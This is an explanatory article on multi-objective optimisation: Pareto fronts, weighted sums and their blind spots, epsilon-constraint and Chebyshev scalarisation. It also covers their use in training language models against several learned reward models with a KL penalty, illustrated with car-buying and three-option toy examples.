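# Scalarisation, lexicographic ordering and hypervolume in multi-objective optimisation, and their use with learned reward functions

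## What does it mean to optimise several objectives at once?

Multi-objective optimisation is the study of how to choose a solution when measures of quality conflict. A new drug, for example, should be potent and cheap to make, with few side effects. With one objective, solutions can be ranked by their scores. With two or more, each solution has a list of scores, and lists have no single natural order. Scalarisation deals with this by combining the list into a single number. Lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives by strict priority, so that a lower one counts only among solutions tied on all the higher ones. Hypervolume measures the quality of a whole set of solutions by the volume of score space that the set dominates. All three methods are decades old and are now also used in training language models, where developers want responses that score well on several learned measures at once.

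### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose a problem has $m$ objectives, and each objective $f_i$ gives every solution $x$ a number. The *objective vector* of $x$ is the list $(f_1(x), \dots, f_m(x))$. Higher numbers are better here; much of the literature minimises instead, which only flips the signs. A solution $x$ *Pareto-dominates* a solution $x'$ if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

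$$f_i(x) \ge f_i(x') \text{ for all } i, \quad \text{and} \quad f_j(x) > f_j(x') \text{ for some } j.$$

*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024) illustrates this with four cars and a buyer who wants a low price and a high top speed. The VW Beetle costs €3,000 and reaches 120 km/h, the BMW €50,000 and 210 km/h, the Ferrari €100,000 and 232 km/h, and the Lincoln €60,000 and 130 km/h. The BMW dominates the Lincoln because it is cheaper and faster. In every other pair, one car is cheaper and the other is faster, so neither dominates the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of objective vectors of all solutions that no other solution dominates. Here it contains the price and speed of the Beetle, the BMW and the Ferrari.

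Whether a solution is on the front depends on the other solutions available and on the objectives. If the buyer rules out silver cars, the BMW is removed and the Lincoln joins the front, because no remaining car dominates it. The Lincoln also joins if the buyer also wants a long car, since at eight metres it is the longest of the four. Adding an objective can remove a solution from the front only by breaking an exact tie, so fronts tend to grow as objectives are added, and dominance then rules out fewer solutions.

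Dominance leaves the Beetle and the Ferrari unranked, but this doesn't mean they are equally good. The buyer may strongly prefer one of them, and finding out which takes more information than the two columns of numbers provide.

A solution is *weakly Pareto optimal*, a weaker condition than Pareto optimality, if no other solution beats it on every objective at once. If a second dealer asks €110,000 for the same Ferrari, the first dealer's offer dominates this one because the speed is the same and the price is lower. But no car on the list is both cheaper and faster than the overpriced Ferrari, so it is still weakly Pareto optimal. The distinction matters because several standard methods guarantee only weak Pareto optimality, and can therefore return the overpriced Ferrari.

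The *ideal point* is the vector of the best values that each objective can reach on its own. For the car buyer it is €3,000 and 232 km/h, but nobody sells a car with that combination. If a solution reached the ideal point, the objectives would not conflict and the front would shrink to that point. The *nadir point* takes the worst value of each objective among the points on the front, here €100,000 and 120 km/h. Emmerich and Deutz point out that with three or more objectives the nadir point is much harder to find than the ideal point, because optimising each objective separately no longer suffices.

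### Three options and a line

A smaller example is enough to separate most of the methods from one another. It has three options and two objectives.

| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

No option dominates another. A beats C by 6 on the first objective but loses by 4 on the second, while B loses to C by 4 on the first and wins by 6 on the second. A beats B by 10 on the first objective and loses by 10 on the second. All three options are therefore on the Pareto front. The ideal point is (10, 10).

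The points on the straight line from A to B have coordinates that add up to 10. C's coordinates add up to 8, so C lies below the line. Any point on the line from (4, 6) to (6, 4) would dominate C, including the midpoint (5, 5), but none of the three options has such scores, so C is Pareto optimal. Because C is worse than the midpoint on both objectives, no weighted sum ever selects it. C's value also depends on whether randomising is allowed, since a coin toss between A and B scores (5, 5) on average.

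A set of points is *convex* if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. That is, if $y$ and $y'$ belong to the set, so does $ty + (1-t)y'$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1. If the set of attainable objective vectors is convex, every compromise between two of them is also attainable. For example, a farmer with ten hectares, each of which yields a tonne of wheat or a tonne of barley, can reach every point on the segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10) by varying the share of land under wheat. Harvesting only four tonnes of each would waste land. The set containing only A, B and C is not convex, because it has no points between them.

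Researchers usually apply the convexity test to a slightly larger set. Emmerich and Deutz add to the front everything that it dominates, and call the front convex if the filled-in region is convex. This removes dents at the back of the attainable set, which don't matter to anyone seeking high scores. For A, B and C, the filled-in region looks like a staircase, and (5, 5) lies outside it. A convex front bulges towards better values, which are low when the objectives are costs and high when they are scores. Convex fronts offer better compromises. At the other extreme, a front made of a few distant points, each best on one objective, forces a choice between the objectives. The example is close to this extreme, with C as a rather poor compromise.

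The dominance relations do not show how poor C is. If C scored (6, 6) instead, it would lie beyond the line from A to B and be an attractive compromise, but it would still neither dominate A or B nor be dominated by either. Methods that go beyond dominance often treat these two versions of C very differently.

### Stating preferences before the search or choosing after it

Once the front is known, someone still has to choose a point on it. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, sort methods by when this decision maker expresses preferences. In *a priori* methods, the decision maker states them first, for instance as weights, and the search returns the best solution by that standard. In *a posteriori* methods, the search returns a set of solutions approximating the front, and the decision maker chooses after seeing the trade-offs. In interactive methods,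 the decision maker states preferences between rounds of search.

Lexicographic ordering is an a priori method: someone ranks the objectives in advance, and the search returns one objective vector. Hypervolume is mostly used in a posteriori methods, because it measures the quality of a set of solutions, and a set is useful mainly to someone who will later choose from it. Scalarisation serves both purposes. One fixed choice of weights yields one solution, and varying the weights can trace out all or part of a front. MOEA/D, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, does the latter by splitting the problem into many scalarised subproblems, solving them in parallel, and sharing solutions between those with similar weights.

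The weakness of stating preferences first is that people have to commit to a trade-off before they know the options. Someone who says that both objectives matter equally may have a balanced solution in mind without suspecting that the only one is C, at (4, 4). After seeing the three options, the same person might decide that a zero on either objective is unacceptable and take C anyway, or might decide that C gives up too much.

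Choosing afterwards avoids this but takes more computation. If the solutions can be listed, the extra computation is small. For two objectives, an algorithm can find the front of $n$ solutions in time proportional to $n \log n$, about what it takes to sort them. When there are too many solutions to list, each point on the front may require its own long optimisation, such as training a neural network. A front of twenty points then takes roughly twenty times as much computation as a single solution, unless the runs can share work.

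### From economics to evolutionary algorithms

The idea began in economics, where each person's satisfaction played the role of an objective. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth looked for the bargains between two traders that no change of terms could improve for both. Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian engineer turned economist, gave the definition behind the term "Pareto optimum" in 1906. He wrote that a community enjoys maximum "ophelimity" (his word for satisfaction) when any small move away from its position would help some members and harm others. In 1951 the economist Tjalling Koopmans called a combination of outputs efficient if no other feasible combination had at least as much of every commodity and more of some. In the same year Kuhn and Tucker applied Koopmans' notion to a "vector" maximum of several functions, in the paper that set out their optimality conditions for nonlinear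 programming. Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, found no mention of Pareto in either work. The phrase "Pareto optimum" appeared in welfare economics in 1950, but the earliest journal articles on optimisation in which Ehrgott could find it date from 1970. By then the field had several other names for the idea, and authors still use "efficient", "noninferior", "nondominated" and "admissible" more or less interchangeably.

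Practical methods developed alongside the theory. In goal programming, a planner sets a target for each objective and minimises the deviations from those targets. Steuer and Zionts, in *Short MCDM History*, trace the method to a 1955 article by Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson. A 1972 conference in South Carolina produced the first major volume on decision making with multiple criteria. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions and improve it by mutation, recombination and selection, so a single run can return many points spread along the front. David Schaffer adapted a genetic algorithm to vector-valued scores in 1985, and the number of such methods grew quickly after the first book on them appeared in 2001.

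### Policies, reward models and the KL penalty

In most of this older work, an engineer can calculate or measure the objectives. This is not the case for language models, and the solutions also look different.

The solution is a *policy*, a possibly randomised rule that maps a situation to an action. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$ and the action is a response $y$. The model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response and samples one according to these probabilities. A policy's score on an objective is the average score of its responses over many prompts, and its objective vector is the list of these averages, one per objective.

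The objectives are often learned, because nobody has a formula for helpfulness. Developers instead show people (or another AI system) two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a *reward model*, a network $r(x, y)$ that assigns each response a score, so that differences in score predict the judgements. The usual formula is

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}.$$

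If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. If one response scores a point higher, the predicted chance that people will prefer it is about 73%, and with a two-point lead it is about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the judgements people gave as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Developers with several objectives can train a separate reward model for each, such as one on judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harmlessness.

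The next step is to train the policy to earn a higher average reward, usually by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely through trial and error. A reward model is only an approximation, though, and it is most reliable on responses like those in its training data. A policy under strong pressure to score well can drift towards unusual text that gets high scores and that people would dislike. The standard restraint is a *KL penalty* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), a cost for moving away from the starting model, or reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then maximises

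$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where both averages run over the prompts and the responses that the new policy produces. The second average is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on responses that the old one rarely gave. If the reference policy splits evenly between two responses and the new policy splits 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37. If the new policy always gives the same one of the two, it is about 0.69.

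The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and for a single reward the best policy makes $\pi(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose A, B and C are three possible responses to a risky request, where A complies in full, B refuses, and C gives a hedged half-answer. The first score is helpfulness and the second is harmlessness. Suppose also that the reference policy gives each response a third of the time and the developer trains on helpfulness alone. With $\beta = 5$, the best policy gives A about 70% of the time, C 21% and B 9%. With $\beta = 1$, it gives A more than 99% of the time.

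The penalised objective is a weighted sum of reward and closeness to the reference policy, with $\beta$ as the relative weight. So even a developer with only one reward model is trading off two objectives.

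## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum find, and which does it miss?

A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a fixed non-negative weight and adds the results. The solver then looks for the solution $x$ that maximises

$$w_1 f_1(x) + \dots + w_m f_m(x).$$

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which solution is best, so most authors make the weights add up to 1. With two objectives, the first then has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$. The weighted sum is popular largely because any algorithm that can optimise one objective can also optimise the sum.

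### What the theorems guarantee

If every weight is positive, any solution that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal. Suppose another solution dominated such a maximiser, $x^*$. It would be at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so its weighted sum would be higher, which contradicts the choice of $x^*$. The result holds whatever the shape of the problem, for a list of cars as well as for smooth functions, provided the solver has found the true maximum.

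If some weights are zero, the winner $x^*$ may be only weakly Pareto optimal. No solution can beat $x^*$ on every objective, because at least one weight is positive and such a solution would have a higher sum. But another solution could tie with $x^*$ on the objectives with positive weights and beat it on one with zero weight. For example, a car buyer who puts all the weight on speed has no reason to prefer a €100,000 Ferrari to the same car at €110,000. Any positive weight on price would make the cheaper one score higher. If the maximum is unique, the winner is Pareto optimal even with zero weights, because any solution that dominated it would have a sum at least as high.

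The converse needs more. If the attainable set is convex, every Pareto optimal solution maximises some weighted sum, a standard result that Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, restate. To prove it, take a point $y^*$ on the front and let $D$ be the set of all vectors that exceed $y^*$ in every coordinate. No attainable vector lies in $D$, because it would dominate $y^*$. So $D$ and the attainable set $Y$ are two convex sets that don't overlap, and a flat surface (with two objectives, a straight line) separates them. In symbols, there are weights $w$, not all zero, with

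$$w \cdot d \ge w \cdot y \quad \text{for all } d \in D \text{ and } y \in Y.$$

None of these weights can be negative, because $D$ extends without limit in every positive direction and a negative weight would make $w \cdot d$ arbitrarily low for some $d$ in $D$. $D$ also contains vectors arbitrarily close to $y^*$, so $w \cdot y^* \ge w \cdot y$ for every attainable $y$, which means $y^*$ maximises the weighted sum. The separating surface is called a supporting hyperplane because it touches $Y$ at $y^*$ and has all of $Y$ on one side. The argument also holds when $Y$ itself is not convex, as long as the region made up of $Y$ and everything it dominates is convex.

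Some of the weights in this theorem may have to be zero. Suppose the attainable vectors fill a quarter of a disc, with both scores non-negative and $y_1^2 + y_2^2 \le 1$. The point (1, 0) is Pareto optimal, but a weighted sum selects it only if the second objective has zero weight. This is because moving from (1, 0) to about (0.995, 0.1) gains twenty times as much on the second objective as it loses on the first, and for smaller moves along the arc the ratio grows without limit.

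Positive weights rule this out. If $x^*$ maximises a sum with positive weights, then for every other solution $x$

$$f_2(x) - f_2(x^*) \le \frac{w_1}{w_2}\,\bigl(f_1(x^*) - f_1(x)\bigr),$$

so nobody can gain more than $w_1/w_2$ units of the second objective per unit of the first given up. Kasprzak and Lewis (2001), in *Pareto Analysis in Multiobjective Optimization Using the Colinearity Theorem and Scaling Method*, credit Geoffrion (1968) with showing that weighted sums work well on convex problems. Geoffrion's term for Pareto optimal solutions with bounded exchange rates is "properly efficient". When the feasible set is convex and the objectives are concave, these are exactly the solutions that positive weights select.

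### The points no weights select

The converse theorem does not hold for the non-convex set of A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4). With weight $w$ on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second, A's sum is $10w$, B's is $10(1-w)$, and C's is $4w + 4(1-w) = 4$. The larger of A's and B's sums is always at least 5, so C is at least 1 below the maximum for every choice of weights, even though it is Pareto optimal.

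Alfaris points out in *Multiobjective Optimization (II)*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that trying more weights doesn't help. Every $w$ below 0.5 returns B, every $w$ above 0.5 returns A, and the two tie at exactly 0.5. Someone who sets equal weights hoping for a balanced result gets one of the two extremes, and someone who sweeps $w$ from 0 to 1 sees a sudden switch and may wrongly conclude that no compromise exists.

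A point on the Pareto front is *supported* if some weighted sum selects it and *unsupported* if none does. A and B are supported and C is not. If C scored (5, 5), it would be supported only at $w = 0.5$, where all three points tie. At (6, 6), it would have the highest weighted sum for every $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. An unsupported point is not necessarily a bad choice. For example, C would still be unsupported at (4.9, 4.9).

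*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains geometrically why weighted sums reach every part of a front only if the front is convex. With two objectives, the points that share a given weighted sum form a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards to the last position where it still touches the attainable set. If the front has a dent, the line may last touch the set at the dent's rims but never inside it, whatever the slope.

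A weighted sum can miss compromises on a smooth front, just as it can in a list of three options. Take a front of losses, where lower is better, with points $(t, 1-t^2)$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. Under equal weights, the weighted sum is 0.5 at each endpoint and 0.625 at $t = 0.5$, the worst value on the front. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested evenly spaced weights on this front and on a quarter circle that curves the same way, with a budget of 16 solutions on each. The weighted sum found only the two endpoints both times, while Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point, found 16 distinct solutions.

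Non-convex fronts also occur outside test functions. Koski documented this weakness of weighted sums in structural design in 1985, and Alfaris still uses Koski's trusses as examples. Williams and Cai warn that weighted sums may work poorly on travelling-salesman and set-covering problems. Solutions to both are discrete, and there is usually no intermediate solution between two routes.

### Even weights, uneven solutions

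Convexity ensures that suitable weights exist for every point on the front, but a search can still miss them. For example, the front for the farmer with ten hectares of wheat and barley is a straight line, so every point on it is supported. But all the points tie at $w = 0.5$, and any other weight selects a single crop. A sweep over a hundred evenly spaced weights that skipped 0.5 would return only the two ends of the line.

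The problem is less extreme on curved fronts, but the solutions still bunch up. Kasprzak and Lewis report that Das and Dennis noted that evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced points even on convex problems. Alfaris's slides compare weighted sums with normal-boundary intersection, a method that Das and Dennis published in 1998 and that searches along evenly spaced parallel lines. Each method produced 17 solutions on a convex front. The variance of the distances between neighbouring solutions was 0.0266 for weighted sums and 0.000023 for normal-boundary intersection. Weighted sums took 1.7 seconds of computing time, and normal-boundary intersection took 2.4.

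Jiang and colleagues explain the bunching by treating the weight as a dial that moves a point along the front. Let $\mathbf{f}(w)$ be the objective vector that the solver returns at weight $w$. They define the traversal speed, the distance travelled so far, and the share of the front covered so far as

$$v(w) = \left\| \frac{d\mathbf{f}(w)}{dw} \right\|, \qquad s(w) = \int_0^w v(p)\,dp, \qquad \Phi(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(1)}.$$

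If $v$ were constant, evenly spaced weights would give evenly spaced solutions along the front. Where $v$ is small, many weights give nearly the same solution, and where it is large, a small change in the weight skips a long stretch of the front.

One of their examples has a single decision variable $x$ and two quadratic losses, $q_1(x-b_1)^2$ and $q_2(x-b_2)^2$. When $b_1$ and $b_2$ are one unit apart, the speed is

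$$v(w) = \frac{2 q_1^2 q_2^2 \sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}{\bigl(w q_1 + (1-w) q_2\bigr)^3}.$$

With $q_1 = q_2 = 1$, the speed varies only between 1.4 and 2. With $q_1 = 1$ and $q_2 = 10$, it is a thousand times higher at $w = 1$ than at $w = 0$. The first half of the weight range then covers about 2% of the front, and the step from 0.9 to 1 covers 76%, partly because the second loss has ten times the range of the first. But even if we measure distances after rescaling both losses to run from 0 to 1, the first half of the weight range covers only about 11% of the front.

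Jiang and colleagues also derive the speed for a policy that chooses among a fixed list of responses under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Each objective is then a reward minus the penalty, and

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}\;\operatorname{Var}(r_1 - r_2),$$

where the variance runs over the responses that the policy gives at weight $w$. The speed is therefore low wherever the policy has settled on one response. For A, B and C, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each a third of the time, the best policy at $w = 0.25$ gives B 96% of the time. At $w = 0.5$ it gives A and B 42% each and C 16%, and at $w = 0.75$ it gives A 96% of the time. The speed in the middle is more than 200 times the speed at either end. A developer who tried six evenly spaced weights would get four policies that almost always give a single response, and only two that mix them to any real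 extent.

The remedy is to space the weights by distance along the front. For $N+1$ solutions, SURF uses the weights $w_n = \Phi^{-1}(n/N)$, where $n$ runs from 0 to $N$. Usually nobody knows $\Phi$ in advance, so the algorithm estimates it as it goes:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train briefly at each one.
2. Measure the distances between neighbouring objective vectors and add them up to get an estimate of $\Phi$.
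3. Move the weights part of the way towards the spacing that this estimate implies, and continue training from the previous solutions.
4. Repeat.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, for two objectives, the error in $\Phi$ shrinks geometrically to a floor proportional to $1/N^2$, under assumptions that include a hidden form of strong convexity. The floor comes from measuring a curve with finitely many straight segments.

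They compared this with evenly spaced weights on three reinforcement learning tasks and one language model, using the same training budget for both methods. In Deep Sea Treasure, an agent on a grid trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it. In Fishwood, an agent chooses between fishing and collecting wood. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to climb a hill quickly while making little use of one of its controls. The language model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, which they trained to summarise Reddit posts. One reward model scored the quality of the summaries and another their faithfulness to the post. The gap ratio in the table is the longest distance between neighbouring solutions divided by the shortest, so perfectly even spacing gives 1.

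| Task | Solutions | Gap ratio, even weights | Gap ratio, SURF | Change in hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 16 | 17.2 | 1.45 | +111% |
| Fishwood | 11 | 1.75 | 1.12 | about 0 |
| Mountain Car | 6 | 75 | 3.75 | +25% |
| Reddit summaries | 6 | 5.89 | 2.93 | +7% |

The Deep Sea Treasure result is the clearest, because the experiment has no randomness and the gain is large. In Fishwood, even weights already gave fairly even solutions, so there was little room for improvement. The Mountain Car figures are noisy. Over eight runs, the standard deviation of the gap ratio was 97 for even weights and 3.75 for SURF.

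The language-model result needs more caution. SURF's gap ratio of 2.93 has a standard deviation of 5.35, and hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03, an increase smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. A steadier measure of spacing, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. Even for this measure, the reported variation is across ten batches of 64 training prompts, so it gives little indication of how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training.

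Even spacing also doesn't guarantee good solutions. Jiang and colleagues tried a shortcut that trains only the two extreme policies and averages their parameters in different proportions. In Deep Sea Treasure this gave a nearly perfect gap ratio of 1.04, but the intermediate solutions were not on the front. Choosing better weights cannot recover unsupported points either, because the solver still maximises a weighted sum. For the two dented fronts, they had to apply their spacing rule to Chebyshev scalarisation instead. They leave problems with three or more objectives, where the front is a surface rather than a curve, to later work.

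### What a weight measures

The result of a weighted sum depends on the units of the objectives, so equal weights don't necessarily mean that both objectives matter equally, although people often read them that way. If the car buyer puts a weight of 0.5 on speed in kilometres per hour and 0.5 on price, which counts negatively, the winning car changes with the unit of price, even though the weights and the buyer's wishes stay the same. In euros, the Beetle wins, because a difference of thousands of euros outweighs any difference in speed. In thousands of euros, the BMW wins, with a sum of 80 against 66 for the Ferrari and 58.5 for the Beetle. In millions of euros, price hardly affects the sum and the Ferrari wins.

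Multiplying an objective by $k$ has the same effect on the sum as multiplying its weight by $k$. Suppose we double the first score of every option in the three-option example, so that A becomes (20, 0) and C becomes (8, 4). At $w = 0.4$, B used to win by 6 to 4, but now A wins by 8 to 6. The switch from B to A has moved from $w = 1/2$ to $w = 1/3$. Jiang and colleagues use this effect in one of their tests, rescaling one of two quadratic losses to change how fast the solution moves along a fixed front as the weights change. If the losses start out on equal scales, tripling the first moves the equal-weights solution from the midpoint between the two optima to a point three quarters of the way from the second optimum to the first. Differences in the spread of two reward models' scores change the effect of a developer's weights in the same way.

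Kasprzak and Lewis use the equivalence in the other direction. They choose the design closest to the ideal point instead of the one with the best weighted sum, and they double an objective's importance by doubling the length of its axis. The front still contains the same designs, but a different one is now closest to the ideal point.

Multiplying an objective by a positive constant can't turn an unsupported point such as C into a supported one, because for any weights on the new scale there are weights on the old scale that pick the same option. A nonlinear transformation can make C supported. Taking the square root of every score changes A to (3.16, 0), B to (0, 3.16) and C to (2, 2), and C then wins for every $w$ between about 0.37 and 0.63. The square root preserves the order of the scores on each objective, so no dominance relation changes. Whether a point is supported therefore depends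 on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order.

A bad choice of units mostly wastes computation for someone who sweeps the weights and chooses a solution afterwards, because too many of the solutions fall in one part of the front. It does more harm to someone who sets the weights first and accepts the resulting solution. The usual fix, which Alfaris's slides also include, is to rescale each objective so that its worst value on the front becomes 0 and its best becomes 1. In the car example, equal weights then select the BMW, which scores 0.66, while the Beetle and the Ferrari each score 0.5.

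This removes the units but makes the weights depend on the range of the available options. Suppose a dealer adds a car that costs €1 million and reaches 250 km/h. The price range is now about ten times as wide, so the €50,000 difference between the BMW and the Ferrari shrinks to about a tenth of its previous size on the new scale. The Ferrari now beats the BMW by 0.88 to 0.82, even though the buyer has no interest in the new car, which scores only 0.5.

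The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. The BMW has the best weighted sum if the buyer values a saving of €1,000 at between 0.44 and 1.91 km/h. The Ferrari is best below that range and the Beetle above it. A buyer who settles on 1 km/h per €1,000 gets the BMW whatever units are used, and the million-euro car makes no difference. But a weighted sum applies the same rate everywhere, and few buyers would give up the same amount of speed for the first thousand euros they save as for the ninetieth.

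## Which other scalarisations reach the missing trade-offs, and at what cost?

The epsilon-constraint method, which Haimes, Lasdon and Wismer introduced in 1971, optimises one objective and sets minimum levels for all the others. A car buyer who can't say what an extra kilometre per hour is worth may still know that the car has to reach 200 km/h. The BMW is the cheapest car that does, so the method finds it without an exchange rate between speed and money.

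### Minimum levels instead of weights

If $f_j$ is the objective to optimise and $\varepsilon_i$ is the minimum level for objective $i$, the problem is

$$\max_x f_j(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(x) \ge \varepsilon_i \text{ for all } i \ne j.$$

If the options are A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4), the method can maximise the first objective while requiring at least 3 on the second. A fails the requirement, and C has a higher first score than B, so the method selects C, which no weighted sum can do. Any minimum above 0 and up to 4 also selects C. A minimum of 0 or less selects A, one above 4 and up to 10 selects B, and one above 10 rules out every option.

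Miettinen's thesis on multi-objective methods gives short proofs of what the method guarantees, without assuming convexity. Any solution $x^*$ that it returns is weakly Pareto optimal, because a solution that beat $x^*$ on every objective would also meet the levels and have a higher $f_j$. Conversely, every Pareto optimal $x^*$ solves the problem with levels $\varepsilon_i = f_i(x^*)$, because a solution that met those levels with a higher $f_j$ would dominate $x^*$.

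The guarantee is only of weak Pareto optimality because options can tie. Suppose there is a fourth option at (4, 3). With the level at 3, it ties with C on the first objective, so a solver may return it even though C dominates it. We can detect this by solving the problem again for each objective in turn, with the levels set to the scores of the solution found. Maximising the second objective with the first at least 4 gives C, which shows that (4, 3) is dominated. If no objective can be improved this way, the solution is Pareto optimal, but *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) points out that with $k$ objectives, each point on the front takes $k$ optimisations.

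A cheaper repair adds a small reward for the other objectives. *ParetoChat* (2026) credits this augmented version to Mavrotas (2009) and writes it as

$$\max_x f_j(x) + \sum_{i \ne j} \rho_i f_i(x) \quad \text{subject to the same levels,}$$

with small positive $\rho_i$. At $\rho = 0.01$, C scores 4.04 and (4, 3) scores 4.03, so the tie is gone. The reward does have to stay small. Above $\rho = 2/3$, B's ten points on the second objective would outweigh C's lead on the first.

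*Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) notes that the objectives don't need normalising, because each level is in its objective's own units. Knowing which levels are feasible is harder. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, count infeasible levels as a more serious drawback than the method's failure to find every weakly optimal point. No solution exists if a level is set too high, and a level has no effect if it is set too low. The usual precaution is to optimise each objective separately first and place the levels within the ranges this reveals. GAMS's *eps-Constraint Method for Multiobjective Optimization*, an implementation for the GAMS modelling system, does this before varying the levels.

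The number of optimisations needed to cover a whole front this way grows quickly with the number of objectives. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026), which uses the method to control systems under uncertainty, gives the number as $l \cdot d^{\,l-1}$ for $l$ objectives and $d$ levels, if each objective takes a turn as the one to optimise. With ten levels, that is 20 optimisations for two objectives and 50,000 for five.

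### Why a multiplier brings the gap back

Many solvers don't enforce a constraint directly. They put a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on it, called a Lagrange multiplier, and optimise without the constraint. For "maximise the first objective with the second at least 3", this means maximising

$$L(x, \lambda) = f_1(x) + \lambda\,(f_2(x) - 3).$$

A scores $10 - 3\lambda$, B scores $7\lambda$ and C scores $4 + \lambda$. A is best for every $\lambda$ below 1, and B for every $\lambda$ above 1. At $\lambda = 1$, A and B tie at 7 and C scores 5. So no multiplier selects C, although C is the correct answer to the constrained problem.

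Because $-3\lambda$ is the same for every option, maximising $L$ is the same as maximising $f_1 + \lambda f_2$. This is a weighted sum with normalised weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ on the first objective, so it cannot select C, which is unsupported.

For any $\lambda$, the maximum of $L$ is an upper bound on the first score of every option that meets the level, because the second term of $L$ is never negative for those options. The lowest of these bounds is the *dual value*. Here it is 7, at $\lambda = 1$, while the best first score of any single option that meets the level is 4. The difference of 3 is the *duality gap*. Convex problems that satisfy a mild regularity condition have no gap, and if the problem is also smooth, the multiplier normally gives the rate at which the two objectives trade off at the solution. In the example, 7 is the first score of the point (7, 3) on the line from A to B,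 and only a random mixture of A and B can reach that point.

An algorithm usually adjusts the multiplier, raising $\lambda$ when the second score is below 3 and lowering it when the score is above 3. Starting from $\lambda = 0$, it picks A, which falls short of the level by 3, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, it picks B, which exceeds the level by 7, so $\lambda$ falls again. If each adjustment is proportional to the gap between the second score and 3, the algorithm ends up picking A about 70% of the time and B about 30%. Stopping the algorithm and keeping its current option gives either A, which breaks the constraint, or B, whose first score is 0 when 4 was possible. Developers often train language models under safety constraints this way, although those policies can randomise.

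Miettinen describes the Lagrangian problem as computationally "almost equal to the weighting method", and adds that duality gaps do not disturb the epsilon-constraint method itself. A solver that enforces the level directly, for example by integer programming or by checking a list, still finds C. So does a one-sided penalty, which charges for falling short of the level but gives no credit for exceeding it:

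$$f_1(x) - \rho \max(0,\, 3 - f_2(x)).$$

Now A scores $10 - 3\rho$, B scores 0 and C scores 4, so C scores highest for every $\rho$ above 2. The multiplier fails because it also raises B's score for the seven points above the level, which are not required. However, the one-sided penalty has a kink at the level, which slows down gradient methods.

### Minimising the largest shortfall

Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) needs no minimum levels. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point $z^*$:

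$$\min_x \max_i \; w_i\,(z_i^* - f_i(x)).$$

*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces Tchebycheff scalarisation to Bowman (1976) and to Steuer and Choo (1983). With the ideal point at (10, 10) and both weights at 1, A's largest shortfall is 10, on the second objective, and B's is 10, on the first. C wins because it falls short by only 6 on each objective. If the weights are $w$ and $1-w$, C wins for every $w$ between 0.375 and 0.625, A wins above that range and B wins below it.

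Every point on the front is reachable, and the proof shows how to pick the weights. Move the ideal point up slightly, so that every solution has a positive shortfall on every objective. Then, for a Pareto optimal $x^*$, set

$$w_i = \frac{1}{z_i^* - f_i(x^*)}.$$

All the weighted shortfalls of $x^*$ now equal 1. A solution with a lower maximum would have a smaller shortfall on every objective, so it would beat $x^*$ on all of them, which is impossible. A weighted sum selects C only if the half-plane beyond some line through C is empty. Chebyshev scalarisation needs only the quadrant above and to the right of C to be empty, which is always the case when C is Pareto optimal.

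The method also gives better control where a front is flat, as in the example of the farmer with wheat and barley. A weight of $w$ on wheat gives $10w$ tonnes of wheat, so evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced solutions rather than only the two ends of the line. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, make the same argument for reinforcement learning, where randomised policies often produce flat stretches of front.

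Weighted sums and Chebyshev scalarisation are the two ends of one family, which minimises

$$\Bigl(\sum_i \bigl(w_i (z_i^* - f_i(x))\bigr)^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

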